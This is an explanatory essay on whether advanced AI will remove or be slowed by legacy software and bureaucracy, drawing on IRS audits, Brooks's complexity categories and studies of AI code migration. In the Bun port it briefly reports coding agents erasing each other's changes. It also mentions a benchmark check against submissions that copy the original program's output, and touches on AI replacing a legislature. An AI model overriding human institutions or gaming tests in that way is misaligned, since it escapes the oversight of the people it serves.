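# Would advanced AI clear away legacy systems and bureaucracy, or be slowed by them?

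## The claim and the kinds of complexity it covers

A legacy system is an old system, usually software, that an organisation still uses although it is costly to change and few people fully understand it. Governments, banks and hospitals rely on many of them. Around the software are rules, forms and procedures of similar age, and the workarounds that staff have invented to get past them. Together these make up an organisation's accumulated complexity. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become far more capable disagree about whether it will clear this complexity away, get stuck in it as people do, or add to it.

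One of the best-known legacy systems is the Individual Master File, the database and programs that hold individual taxpayers' accounts at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In WLRN's *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026), Dave Hinchman, who directs work on information technology (IT) at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, dates the system to 1970 and says the IRS still runs it. GAO's *Information Technology*, an audit of January 2023, makes it older, giving its age as 60 years. Its code is in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, and in assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions one by one. People who can maintain such code are scarce and increasingly expensive. The IRS also cannot treat the Master File as an isolated system, because virtually all of its other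 applications depend on the output, directly or indirectly, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a review of the IRS's modernization programs.

The IRS began work on a replacement in 2009 and had spent $2 billion on it by September 2024. One milestone, replacing selected functions, slipped from 2014 to 2023. In 2021 the agency aimed to finish in 2030. It then suspended two projects essential to the replacement, and by September 2024 it was aiming for fiscal year 2028. It also postponed a switch to a new processing engine until after the 2025 filing season. That delay would cost up to $70 million, according to a watchdog cited in Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). In March 2025 the IRS paused its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities. As of June 2026, GAO was still waiting for details of the framework that would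 replace them.

Nobody knows exactly how much the federal government as a whole pays to keep legacy systems running. GAO's *Information Technology* (July 2025), a government-wide audit, puts federal IT spending at more than $100 billion a year, of which about 80 percent goes to operating and maintaining existing systems. For fiscal year 2025, the 24 major agencies planned to spend $83 billion, or 79 percent of their IT spending, on operations and maintenance. The share was about 75 percent in fiscal year 2015, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2016), so a decade of modernization plans has not brought it down.

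These sums also cover operators, licences and help desks for newer systems, although the WLRN article attributes the whole maintenance budget to old technology. GAO could not say how much of the money goes to legacy systems, because agencies do not have to report which of their investments are legacy. Agencies also define the word differently. The Department of Defense calls a system "legacy" when it plans to retire it within three years, so a sixty-year-old system with no retirement date would not count.

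GAO asked each agency to name the three systems it most needed to modernize, scored the 69 systems named, and picked out the 11 most in need of modernization. These are between 23 and 60 years old. Eight use outdated programming languages, and seven run with known security weaknesses. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten systems that GAO picked out in 2019.

### Two arguments

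The case for expecting AI to clear all this away runs roughly as follows.

1. Accumulated complexity persists because skilled human attention is scarce and costly. Too few people have the time and knowledge to understand old systems and replace them.
2. Advanced AI will make this kind of attention cheap and plentiful.
3. Nothing else of much weight holds the complexity in place.
4. So, once advanced AI exists, most accumulated complexity will go.

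People who make the argument tend not to state the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. If a shortage of programmers and a disagreement in Congress both keep a system in place, the disagreement can still keep it there after the shortage ends.

*Society's Technical Debt and Software's Gutenberg Moment*, an essay by Paul Kedrosky and Eric Norlin of SK Ventures, makes an economic version of the claim. Its abstract, reproduced in *When LLMs Collide With Software Development and Economics* (Feld, 2023), says that waves of innovation begin when something costly becomes "cheap enough to waste". It argues that software has been too expensive for decades, so society has produced too little of it and carries an immense technical debt. Kedrosky and Norlin expected AI that writes code to shrink this debt dramatically across the whole economy.

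The debt they had in mind consists of software that nobody has written, as the long quotations in a reply by Ed Frank for the software consultancy Test Double (2023) show. A society could write all of its missing software and still keep the Master File, so the essay supports the second premise and has little bearing on the first and third. Frank, who has worked in software for over thirty years and has taught economics, doubts that the shortage exists and knows of no metric that would prove it. Where companies build software badly, he blames people and processes: pressure to ship quickly, oversized teams, and budgets that fund short projects instead of lasting products. He fears that AI will let the same companies produce inefficient code much faster, but neither he nor the essay offers any measurements.

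The price of code, at least, has fallen as Kedrosky and Norlin expected. The software engineer Charity Majors, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that in 2025 code production became "effectively free and instant". This is a practitioner's judgement, not a statistic, and in the title of her piece she calls for more engineering discipline rather than less. Making new code cheaper to produce also does not by itself make old code easier to understand.

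A much broader version of the claim, found in online discussions of AI risk, has little to do with the price of software. Its proponents argue that smarter participants could solve most failures of institutions and coordination. Systems vastly more competent than people would therefore change the situation completely, and today's institutional difficulties would last a few decades at most. Critics reply that this assumes ordinary human institutions will lose control. Proponents answer that institutions have always had to adapt, as they did to the internet and the spread of democracy, and that coordination can improve without anyone seizing power.

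Whether advanced AI would remove this complexity depends largely on who holds authority once it is in use. An AI that advises a legislature leaves existing rules in force until the legislature changes them. If the AI has replaced the legislature, those rules no longer bind it, but the transfer of power removed the complexity, and intelligence at most made that transfer possible.

The opposing argument accepts that attention will become cheap.

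1. Accumulated complexity also contains requirements that nobody wrote down, safeguards against past failures, and bargains between people who want different things.
2. Cheap attention does not by itself recover a requirement that left no trace, make a safeguard unnecessary, or release the parties to a bargain.
3. So much of the complexity will outlast the shortage of attention. An AI will have to work through it at the pace it allows, or build on top of it.

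*The Lasting Creak of Legacy Code*, an essay against the hope that a superintelligence will sort out human institutions, makes this case somewhat heatedly. It treats law as legacy code, in which every statute and form solves a problem that someone once met, and calls friction "the record of how we've negotiated living together". Its main historical example is the French Revolutionary calendar of 1793, with its ten-day weeks and ten-hour days, which failed even though it was tidier than the old calendar. Workers had one rest day in ten instead of one in seven, every clock needed replacing, and trade with other countries required constant conversion.

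The example is good, but it doesn't prove as much as the author wants. The same revolution produced the metric system, which was just as decimal and also very disruptive, yet most of the world adopted it after decades of resistance. The difficulty of coordinating a change can defeat a clean design or only delay it. The essay also mentions two hidden safeguards, an office that exists because someone died in 1973 and a form that stops a kind of fraud committed in 1989, but it documents neither. They illustrate what a hidden safeguard would look like. One would need to know how common such safeguards are, and the essay leaves that open.

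The history of federal modernization partly supports both sides. Hinchman's remarks about scarce programmers fit the first premise of the argument that AI would clear away legacy systems. The IRS, however, does not seem to have stopped for lack of money. Congress had appropriated about $4.8 billion for modernizing its business systems, available through fiscal year 2031. In fiscal year 2024, the agency spent $512 million less than planned on the programs that GAO tracked, although an agency that cannot hire people will also underspend. The 2025 pause resulted from a change in priorities. Hinchman also describes managers who cannot justify modernization over other uses of the same money, and an attitude of "if it works, don't fix it".

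Since 2001, the Department of Veterans Affairs has abandoned three attempts to modernize its health records system because of poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. It paused a fourth after introducing the new system at five medical centres, because veterans and clinicians said it was not meeting expectations. More programmers might have helped with delivery, but it is less clear that they would have helped the department learn what clinicians needed.

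Someone who expects AI to clear away legacy systems and bureaucracy can reasonably reply that slowness causes many of these other problems. A replacement that takes sixteen years has to survive every change of leadership along the way. Bogage counts six leaders at the IRS before Frank Bisignano took charge in October 2025 (*IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season*). If AI cut the job to a few months, hardly anyone would have time to cancel it. The reply works only if those months include checking and installing the new system as well as writing its code.

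### Debt, essence and accident

"Technical debt" has a more exact meaning than the one Kedrosky and Norlin gave it. The programmer Ward Cunningham coined the phrase while working on WyCash, a financial product. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, which Kim and Wang present as a transcript of a talk, he says he needed a way to explain refactoring, which means reorganising a program's code without changing what the program does. As his team learned more about the application, he wanted the program to look as if they had known it all from the start. Releasing early is like borrowing, because the team gets something sooner and learns from it. Refactoring repays the loan. A team that only adds features pays interest by working more and more slowly, and in the end the program contains none of their understanding and they make no progress at all.

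Allspaw, in *Misusing the Metaphor*, stresses that "technical debt" originally covered explicit decisions to gain time now and repay it later. The term now means, more broadly, the extra future work that earlier shortcuts or an outdated design cause in software, whether or not anyone chose to take on that work. Only the wider sense fits the Master File, because COBOL and assembly language were sensible choices in their day, and the debt built up as the programmers who knew them retired and the surrounding computers changed.

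Cunningham's account of technical debt is still useful for thinking about AI because it treats the debt as lost understanding. An AI that works out what a large program does and why reduces the debt by recovering that understanding. But it can only work from what survives in the code, in documents or in the memories of the people who run the system.

The other distinction comes from Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the work of building software into essential and accidental tasks. The essential tasks are designing the "complex conceptual structures" that make up the software, which specify what data there are, how they relate, and what should happen in each case. The accidental tasks are expressing those structures in a programming language and fitting them into a machine's limits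 of speed and memory. "Accidental" is used in a sense that goes back to Aristotle, for a feature that a thing could lack and still be the same thing, and does not mean "by chance". Necessary complexity is complexity that the task requires however well people build the system. Accidental complexity comes from how they built it, and they could remove it without losing anything.

Brooks used the distinction to forecast that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity within a decade. Most of the big past gains had come from removing accidental obstacles, such as awkward programming languages. Let *a* be the share of all effort that still goes to accidental tasks. If an invention eliminates that effort, the work goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. With *a* at one half, it goes twice as fast. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks did not believe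 it was that high.

The calculation is sound, but it assumes that tools help only with the accidental part, as better programming languages did. An AI that can interview users, propose a data structure and notice conflicting requirements also helps with the necessary part, so Brooks's ceiling does not apply to it in the same way. His distinction still holds, because an AI may handle necessary complexity faster than people do but cannot remove it while the task stays the same.

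Which complexity counts as necessary also depends on what a person has the power to change. Brooks observed that much of the complexity in software is arbitrary and comes from the human institutions that the software has to fit. A programmer at the IRS must treat every clause of the tax code as necessary because the program has to apply it, but Congress could change any of them.

### Chesterton's fence

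Chesterton's fence is the well-known rule that one should learn why a barrier exists before removing it. It comes from a story in *The Thing* (1929), by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may get permission to destroy the fence once he can explain what it is for. The rule allows removing a fence whose purpose has lapsed, although people often cite it as a defence of leaving things alone.

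AI could make it easier to find out why a strange rule exists before removing it. Nobody at a large agency has time to read every memo, court ruling and change log behind the rule, but an AI could. The rule may still serve a purpose that the AI fails to find, however. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of an agency's puzzling rules still serve a purpose, and that an AI finds that purpose nine times out of ten and never reports one that doesn't exist. If it finds no purpose for a rule, the chance that the rule still has one is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4 percent. If the records are so poor that the AI finds only half of the purposes, the chance is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or about 18 percent.

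Whether 4 percent is acceptable depends on what happens when the guess is wrong. At those odds, an agency can drop a redundant internal report, but it probably should not drop a check that prevents it from paying refunds to the wrong people. A more intelligent searcher improves the odds by inferring more from faint clues. Once the clues run out, someone has to try the removal in a small, reversible way and watch what happens, which can't be rushed.

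### Four kinds of complexity

Brooks's two categories are enough for a programmer who knows what the software is supposed to do, but they are too few for an institution, so it helps to add two more. Protective complexity comes from safeguards, which look like waste to anyone who has forgotten the danger they guard against. Contested complexity comes from arrangements that persist because they are useful to particular people, however much they burden everyone else.

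| Kind | Example in software | Example in an institution | What would have to happen for it to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Necessary**: the task itself requires it | Code that applies the tax rules to each return | Making sure that a refund reaches the right person | The task changes, for instance because Congress simplifies the tax |
| **Accidental**: it comes from how people built the system, and nobody would lose anything by its removal | Assembly code that fits the machines of the 1960s | Tax agency staff who log in to at least eight systems to answer callers' questions | Someone understands the old arrangement, builds a better one and installs it |
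| **Protective**: checks, delays and duplication that prevent errors or abuse | Running the old and new programs side by side and comparing the results | A legal barrier between tax records and other agencies | The danger passes, or a cheaper safeguard does the same job |
| **Contested**: some people want it gone, and others benefit from it and want to keep it | A supplier's closed data format, which makes it expensive for customers to leave | A tax deduction that makes the forms longer | Those who benefit agree, accept compensation or lose the fight |

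Real cases seldom fit in only one row. Bogage reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signed an agreement to share tax information with the Department of Homeland Security about people the administration suspected of being in the country illegally. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked the arrangement, holding that it violated taxpayers' right to privacy. The officials who wanted the data saw the barrier around tax records as an obstacle, while the judge saw it as a protection. An engineer who found two unconnected government databases could not tell from the code whether the gap was an oversight or a legal requirement.

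For this reason, people also disagree about how to sort the complexity. Those who want to remove something will call it accidental, while those who profit from it will call it protective. Political scientists have theories about why the second group so often wins. A very capable AI could settle some of these disputes by showing, for example, that a second signature has not caught an error in twenty years, but someone could answer that the signature works by deterring people. More facts will also not settle how much privacy to give up for how much enforcement.

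GAO does not break down its spending figures by these four kinds of complexity. If nine tenths of the burden were accidental, the argument that AI would clear it away would be mostly right even if its third premise were false. If half were protective or contested, much of the burden would remain even if AI made attention abundant.

### What AI might do to it, and how capable an AI

AI can interact with accumulated complexity in four ways. It may remove the complexity by replacing the old system with a simpler one that does the same work. It may work around the complexity, leaving the old system in place underneath. It may be slowed by the complexity, or it may add to it.

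The IRS has already chosen to work around its old programs, with or without much help from AI. According to Bogage, it has dropped an earlier plan to overhaul much of its mainframe, the large central computer that runs those programs, and is instead pursuing a shortcut that connects dozens of separate internal data systems. That may well be quicker for staff, but the IRS now has to maintain the connecting layer as well as the old programs, so a workaround can end up adding complexity over the years.

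The same agency also provides an example of AI being slowed. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* describes an AI tool, still awaiting deployment, that would decide where to send taxpayers' mail after scanning. The tool can only route mail that has been scanned, and the agency's independent taxpayer advocate judged mostly paperless processing "unattainable" for 2026 because vendor problems had pushed most paper returns back to manual processing.

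An organisation can get all four results in the same year, in different departments. The claim that AI will clear away legacy systems is therefore best read as a claim about the overall balance of these results over a given period. If legacy systems slowed AI down for ten years and AI then removed them quickly, which side looked right would depend on whether the claim was judged during that decade or after it.

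The answer also depends on which AI one has in mind. Today's agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing code, under human supervision. The Treasury listed 129 uses of AI in its latest inventory, up from 54 a year earlier, and 61 of them are at the IRS. They include a coding assistant for automated tests and a tool that generates artificial data for testing the tax-processing systems, both directly relevant to modernization. The agency's two agentic tools were not yet in use. The IRS is under pressure to go faster. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that it cut more than a quarter of its staff last year and has hardly grown since. The inventory is decent evidence of the speed of adoption, but agencies install tools late, so it is poor evidence of what the best models can do.

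Next comes AI that is as good as a competent programmer, lawyer or manager and available in any number. This would end the shortage in the first premise of the clearing-away argument. Organisations that already have plenty of skilled people offer a rough test of what would follow. Technology companies are one example, and *The Lasting Creak of Legacy Code* points out that the industry still took decades to retire Flash, a browser add-on for animation and video. Millions of web pages belonging to other people depended on Flash, and those people had to act too. AI workers would also help the owners of such pages, but only if the owners had a reason to make the change.

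A superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, might do things that no number of ordinary workers could. It might infer an unwritten requirement from faint traces in the data, design a safeguard that costs a tenth of the old one, or find a bargain that leaves every party better off. It therefore looks very likely to clear away accidental complexity, and some protective complexity too if people have grounds to trust the new safeguards. Necessary complexity would remain, but a superintelligence could handle it with little effort. Contested complexity is the hardest to predict. Persuasion and clever deals would remove some of it, but where the law requires a person's consent, that person can still refuse, however skilfully the superintelligence asks.

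### The order of the questions

Anyone judging the claim, whether for one system or a whole society, should first identify the kind of complexity involved, then work outwards from the software to the world around it. The order matters because a bad answer early on limits what the later steps can achieve. For example, code that an AI rewrites in an afternoon is not much use if nobody can check it for three years. Each question should be asked about both today's AI and a superintelligence, because more intelligence would overcome only some of the limits.

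1. Which parts of the complexity are necessary, accidental, protective or contested, and who disputes the sorting?
2. Can AI understand the old software well enough to rewrite it, including the requirements that nobody wrote down?
3. Can anyone show that the replacement gives the same results as the original for every input that matters?
4. Can the operators install it while the system keeps running?
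5. Where a rule is the obstacle, who has the power to shorten it, and would they want to?
6. Is AI adding complexity faster than it removes it, given that software tends to decay as people change it?
7. If repair is hopeless, can someone build a new system beside the old one and draw its users away?
8. How much time does the whole process save, once one counts the steps that stay slow?
9. Do the delays that remain make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely, or do old systems and slow institutions make one harder to prevent?

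## Reading and rewriting old software

Migration means moving a working system to a new programming language or platform. To migrate a legacy program, an AI agent has to find out what the program does, and much of that depends on files, settings and other programs that the code refers to but doesn't contain.

1. The agent maps the system. It lists the files, finds where execution begins, follows the calls from one program to the next, and notes which programs share data.
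2. It recovers the business rules, meaning the checks and calculations that the organisation relies on, such as a rule that large purchases need a second approval.
3. It translates the code piece by piece, following a guide that pairs each construct in the old language with one in the new.
4. It compiles the new code. A compiler turns source code into something a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, so its error messages show the agent what to repair.
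5. It runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results.
6. It corrects the differences and goes back to step 4.

The aim is behavioural equivalence, which means that the new system gives the same results as the old one for every input that matters. Steps 4 to 6 give the agent constant feedback, since a compiler error or a wrong total is easy to notice. The mapping and rule-recovery steps give it much less. If the agent overlooks a file at the start, nothing will fail later unless somebody has written a test that needs that file.

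Current models do the translating and correcting well. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) ran such a procedure on a standard suite of COBOL programs that average about 1,200 lines and come with known correct outputs. With three models from 2025, the Python versions ran and passed every test in 87 to 94 percent of attempts. Letting the model choose the order of the steps raised that rate by a few points, but it required processing up to 3.5 times as much text as a fixed order and gave less consistent results. One reservation is that Lwin works for a company in the modernization business. A bigger one is that each program in the suite stands alone and comes with its tests, so there is hardly anything to map.

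*COBOL modernization with AI*, a guide published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues that modernization stalled because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI reverses this. In the procedure it recommends, the AI agent traces dependencies and drafts documentation and tests, while the organisation's engineers decide what to move first, what the new design should be, and whether the tests are good enough. The guide promises projects that take "quarters instead of years" but offers no measurements. Shares in IBM, whose mainframes run a great deal of COBOL, fell after the guide appeared. Investors evidently took the threat seriously, but the fall doesn't show what the tool can do.

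### Why COBOL is hard

Models learn programming languages mostly from public code, and banks and governments rarely publish theirs. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoSTAR* that COBOL makes up 0.0186 percent, or about one part in 5,400, of the programming-language text in The Stack v3, a large public collection of code.

COBOL also has its own rules for arithmetic. The programmer declares how many decimal digits each number has, and the program discards any that do not fit. If a calculation gives two thirds of a dollar and the field has two decimal places, COBOL stores 0.66 unless the programmer has asked for rounding. A translation that rounds will store 0.67, a difference of $10,000 over a million such accounts. Large numbers can also lose their leading digits, so moving 1,000 into a three-digit field leaves 000. Someone may have corrected for this decades ago in another program,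 so the translator has to reproduce the odd behaviour or find the correction too.

As Lin and colleagues point out, these declarations sit in a different part of the program from the instructions that use them, so an agent that reads only the instructions cannot tell how a number will behave. Often the declarations are in separate files, called copybooks, that programs share. Scripts in another language, job control language, specify which programs the mainframe runs, in what order and on which files. An agent that has only the COBOL source is missing both the copybooks and these scripts.

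One remedy for the shortage of public COBOL code is to generate more. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) found about 41,000 distinct COBOL files on GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code. They had a general model translate Java programs into COBOL, discarded the translations that failed their checks, and trained a specialised model on the rest. In tests on 143 short exercises, the specialised model turned Java into correct COBOL 35 percent of the time, against 2 percent for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. From COBOL to Java, the usual direction for a migration, GPT-4o got 85 percent right and the specialised model 84 percent. The shortage of examples seems to hurt models' ability to write COBOL far more than their ability to read it.

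Dau and colleagues also asked three professional COBOL developers to rank anonymous solutions to ten tasks. The developers put COBOL-Coder first in eight of nine rankings for translating into COBOL, but in only one of six for translating out of it. The rankings are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because only three developers took part and the competitors included models as old as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The developers' requirements for production use are less dated. They wanted code that always compiles, predictable handling of failed file and database operations, and a way to restart a broken batch job from a checkpoint. They also wanted the model to follow their organisation's conventions and to understand its copybooks, job scripts and dependencies between programs. Most of these requirements concern the system around the program, which none of the 143 exercises tested. The developers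 compared the models to junior colleagues who produce first drafts.

### What the best agents score

A harder and more current test is Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark from a company that evaluates AI models. The agent receives a working program and instructions, and must rewrite the program in another language without internet access. Vals AI then runs the new version through tests that the agent has never seen. A separate check gives a score of zero to any submission that wraps the original program, copies its output or stays in the old language.

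The first version of the benchmark has two parts. One part uses 30 open-source command-line programs, which users operate by typing text. Each is written in one of five modern languages, and the agent has to translate it into the other four, making 120 migrations with roughly 100 to 400 tests each. In the other part, the agent translates ten COBOL programs into Java. The score is the average share of hidden tests passed, with every original program counting equally.

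Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score in July 2026, at about 55 percent. By 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached almost 70 percent. The 30 command-line programs count for three quarters of the total score, so readers can calculate the COBOL scores from the published totals.

| Model | Overall | Command-line programs | COBOL (calculated) | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
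| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70% | $75.83 | 3 h 20 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | 67.5% | 68% | $44.36 | 59 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1% | 63.5% | 70% | $6.51 | 1 h 36 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1% | 60.1% | 40% | $112.10 | 1 h 49 min |
| GPT 5.5 | 45.2% | 36.9% | 70% | $6.44 | 32 min |

The COBOL scores look odd. GPT 5.5, an older model, does about half as well as Sonnet 5.5 on modern languages but just as well on COBOL. Of the 30 highest-ranked models, 22 score almost exactly 70 percent on COBOL, and none scores higher. Models of such different strength are unlikely to have reached the same score by chance. They may all have failed the same three of the ten programs, possibly because of a fault in the tests. If so, this part of the benchmark cannot distinguish good models from very good ones. Fable 5's unusually poor COBOL result also accounts for about half of the rise between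 July and October.

Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has revised tests and a new harness (the software that gives the model its tools). By November the best score on it was about 87 percent, again with Sonnet 5.5. The rise from 70 to 87 percent does not show progress, because the model is the same. Even a perfect COBOL result would have added only 7.5 points to its old score, so the new harness and the other revised tests presumably explain the rest. Any single percentage is therefore a risky measure of how much old software AI can migrate.

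An average score can also hide how few programs come out completely right. In a comparison that Vals AI made before Sonnet 5.5 was added to the table, GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 of the 120 command-line migrations. Fable 5 passed every test on six of them, and no other model passed every test on any. An organisation can't pay people with a payroll program that passes only 70 percent of its tests. The program is a draft, and the organisation still has to find and fix its faults.

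### A shopping-mall system in Visual Basic

Benchmarks mostly use programs that somebody has tidied up for the purpose, but *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) studied a program without that preparation. The program manages shopping malls for more than 200 clients, has been in use for over twenty years, and is written in Visual Basic 6, a language Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The study used 12 features from two add-on modules, one for metering water and energy and one for purchasing. The features ranged from a screen that lists brand names, at 926 lines of code, to a purchase-approval process of nearly 12,000 lines.

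Before the experiment, Alves, who maintains the system, went through the old code by hand and listed 331 rules and database operations that the new version had to reproduce. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, got one attempt at each feature, with written instructions about the old and new designs but no human feedback. Alves then ran both versions, compared what they stored in the database, and checked the new code against his list. A second engineer independently judged the 160 rules and agreed with him on 149.

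The whole job took the agent 59 minutes and cost $50.29. The agent reproduced 70 percent of the listed items overall: 92 percent for the six simple features, 81 percent for the four of medium complexity, and 47 percent for the two complex ones.

The agent wrote something wrong in only six of the 100 failures. In the other 94, it left something out, although the relevant code was in its folder. In 42 cases it skipped whole neighbouring functions, such as data imports, reports and e-mail notifications, and in another 42 it missed individual rules or database operations. In the remaining ten, it left out connections to other modules. The agent tended to reproduce the core of a feature and leave out the parts around it.

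In the old purchasing module, a request above a certain authority level stays pending until the right people have received an e-mail and approved it. The new version saved the request without sending an e-mail or waiting for approval. The agent also missed a filter that hides brands without a valid number, because it looked for rules in the files that describe the business and a programmer had put this one in the code for a screen. Code that kept its rules in one place scored higher regardless of size. A feature with over 4,000 lines scored 92 percent on its rules, while the 926-line brand screen scored 67 percent.

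Two complex features from one system are too few to establish a general success rate. The model was also several months old when the study appeared in August, and the agent had only one attempt, without most of the feedback that makes agents effective. At about $10 for a complex feature, an organisation could afford to run the agent twenty times and have other agents look for omissions. But it would still need something like Alves's list to know when to stop. Alves could make that list because he knew the system, and the organisations with the worst legacy problems have lost the people with that knowledge.

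### The Bun port

The most striking rewrite of 2026 was of Bun, a tool for running programs in JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a browser. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month, and its original author, Jarred Sumner, was available during the rewrite. He wrote the first version in a year, using Zig, a language in which the programmer must release each piece of memory once the program has finished with it. Mistakes in doing so had caused a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, a rival language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

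By 2026 Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it, during which users would get no fixes or new features. He rewrote it in 11 days that May, using about 50 automated workflows, most of them with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product.

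Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Another workflow read every field of every data structure to work out how long each piece of memory had to last, which Rust, unlike Zig, requires the programmer to state. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. Within about two minutes they were interfering with each other, because they shared one copy of the code and some had run commands that set aside or erased everyone's changes. He forbade those commands and divided the work among four copies, with 16 agents on each.

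At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At least two other agents reviewed each writer's code. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One piece of code compiled cleanly and looked plausible, but it freed memory that another component was still using and would later have freed again. A reviewer caught the error before the code was added to the codebase.

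The agents took about two days to write the Rust code, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and at that point nothing compiled. They then worked through about 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours. Next they got Bun's individual commands working, then its tests, and then cleaned up the code. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output. When he found a fault, he changed the workflow that had caused it instead of fixing the code by hand.

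Bun was close to an ideal case for this method. The team had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests, about a million individual checks, could run against either version. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. Bun's designer could say within hours how its parts should translate. The program was five years old, its source code was complete, and nobody had to move customer records to a new format. The IRS's Master File has almost none of these advantages.

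Sumner also chose the easiest kind of rewrite. He told the agents to keep the old architecture and produce Rust that looked like a direct conversion from Zig, leaving a more natural style for later. This made the new code much easier to check against the old, but it also kept the old design. Lin and colleagues describe the same effect in older conversion tools for COBOL, whose output programmers call "JOBOL", meaning Java with the structure of COBOL. A port like this can remove problems caused by the old language while leaving most of the other accidental complexity in place.

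The Rust version of Bun did go into use. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Outside Claude Code, it was available only as a preview, and as of 19 July, 11 weeks after the agents had started, Willison could find no regular release. He and Sumner both wrote roughly two months after the port, too early to count the faults that emerge with long use.

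### Developers who already know their code

An earlier experiment is often cited as evidence that AI slows programmers down. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit research institute that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports a 20 percent slowdown, but the uncertainty was large, with Dubach giving a range from 2 to 39 percent.

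METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. In Dubach's summary, developers who had taken part before needed an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though a slowdown remains possible for both groups. METR considers these data unreliable because many developers declined to take part, or withheld some of their tasks, as they no longer wanted to work without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed those who gained most. METR thinks developers were likely getting more out of AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

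The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date, and it was never a good guide to legacy systems. The developers in METR's study knew their projects well, so an assistant that could read code quickly saved them little reading. Such an assistant is far more useful at an agency where nobody remembers how the code works, but that agency is also less able to notice when the AI has misread something.

### Which of these limits are limits of skill

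Most of the failures so far look like mistakes that better models will stop making. The agent that dropped the approval e-mail had the code for it in its folder, and a more careful reader would have kept the e-mail. The manuals explain COBOL's peculiar decimal arithmetic. The scarcity of training examples is also easing. Lin and colleagues created 3,764 COBOL programs with tested behaviour and used them to train a small model to summarise COBOL code. In an evaluation on real company systems, it beat a model about thirty times its size by 4 to 8 percent on accuracy, completeness and conciseness. An AI as good as a competent programmer would make few of these mistakes, and a superintelligence should make hardly any.

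Other failures happen because the agent lacks access. In the Visual Basic system, one rule forbids users to delete certain codes, and the program loads one of those codes from the database each time it starts. An agent with the source but not the database cannot know which code it is, however intelligent the agent is. It also cannot know what a mainframe's job scripts contain if it has no permission to read them. Organisations can solve this by granting access, although in a bank or a tax agency that decision may take longer than the translation.

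More intelligence helps least when no record remains of why a rule was added, as with Chesterton's fence. The filter that hides brands without a valid number may keep a report from crashing, or it may be left over from a data import that someone cleaned up fifteen years ago. If both histories would have left the same code and data, no amount of reading will show which one happened.

The agent can copy the filter into the new language without knowing the reason for it, and the translation will be right in either case. The reason matters only to someone who wants to delete the filter. AI is therefore likely to get good at moving old systems into modern languages well before it can safely simplify them, and an organisation may end up with all of its old rules in new code. It would have solved its shortage of COBOL programmers, and later changes would cost less, but it would still have to decide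 which rules it needs.

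## Checking that the replacement behaves like the original

An organisation that moves its old rules into new code needs to know that the new code applies them in the same way. Checking it against the manual is not enough, because people and other programs come to depend on what the old system actually does, including things its designers never intended. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, states that with enough users, every observable behaviour of a system will have somebody relying on it.

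*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a test of 20 migrations of open-source projects, gives several examples of replacements that behaved differently from the originals. ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, reads a header in each upload to decide which of two routines should handle it. The original cuts the header off at the first space or semicolon. One migrated version cut it off only at a semicolon, so an upload with one extra space went to the other routine. The benchmark's designers did not know about this rule when they wrote their tests. In another project, a library for reading data files accepted a comma in place of the decimal point in a time of day, but its replacement treated the same text as an ordinary string.

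Some of these behaviours are long-standing mistakes, which Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) call "broken-as-usual" in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*. The system departs from its original product definition, but over the years the departure has become part of the product, so a faithful copy has to keep it.

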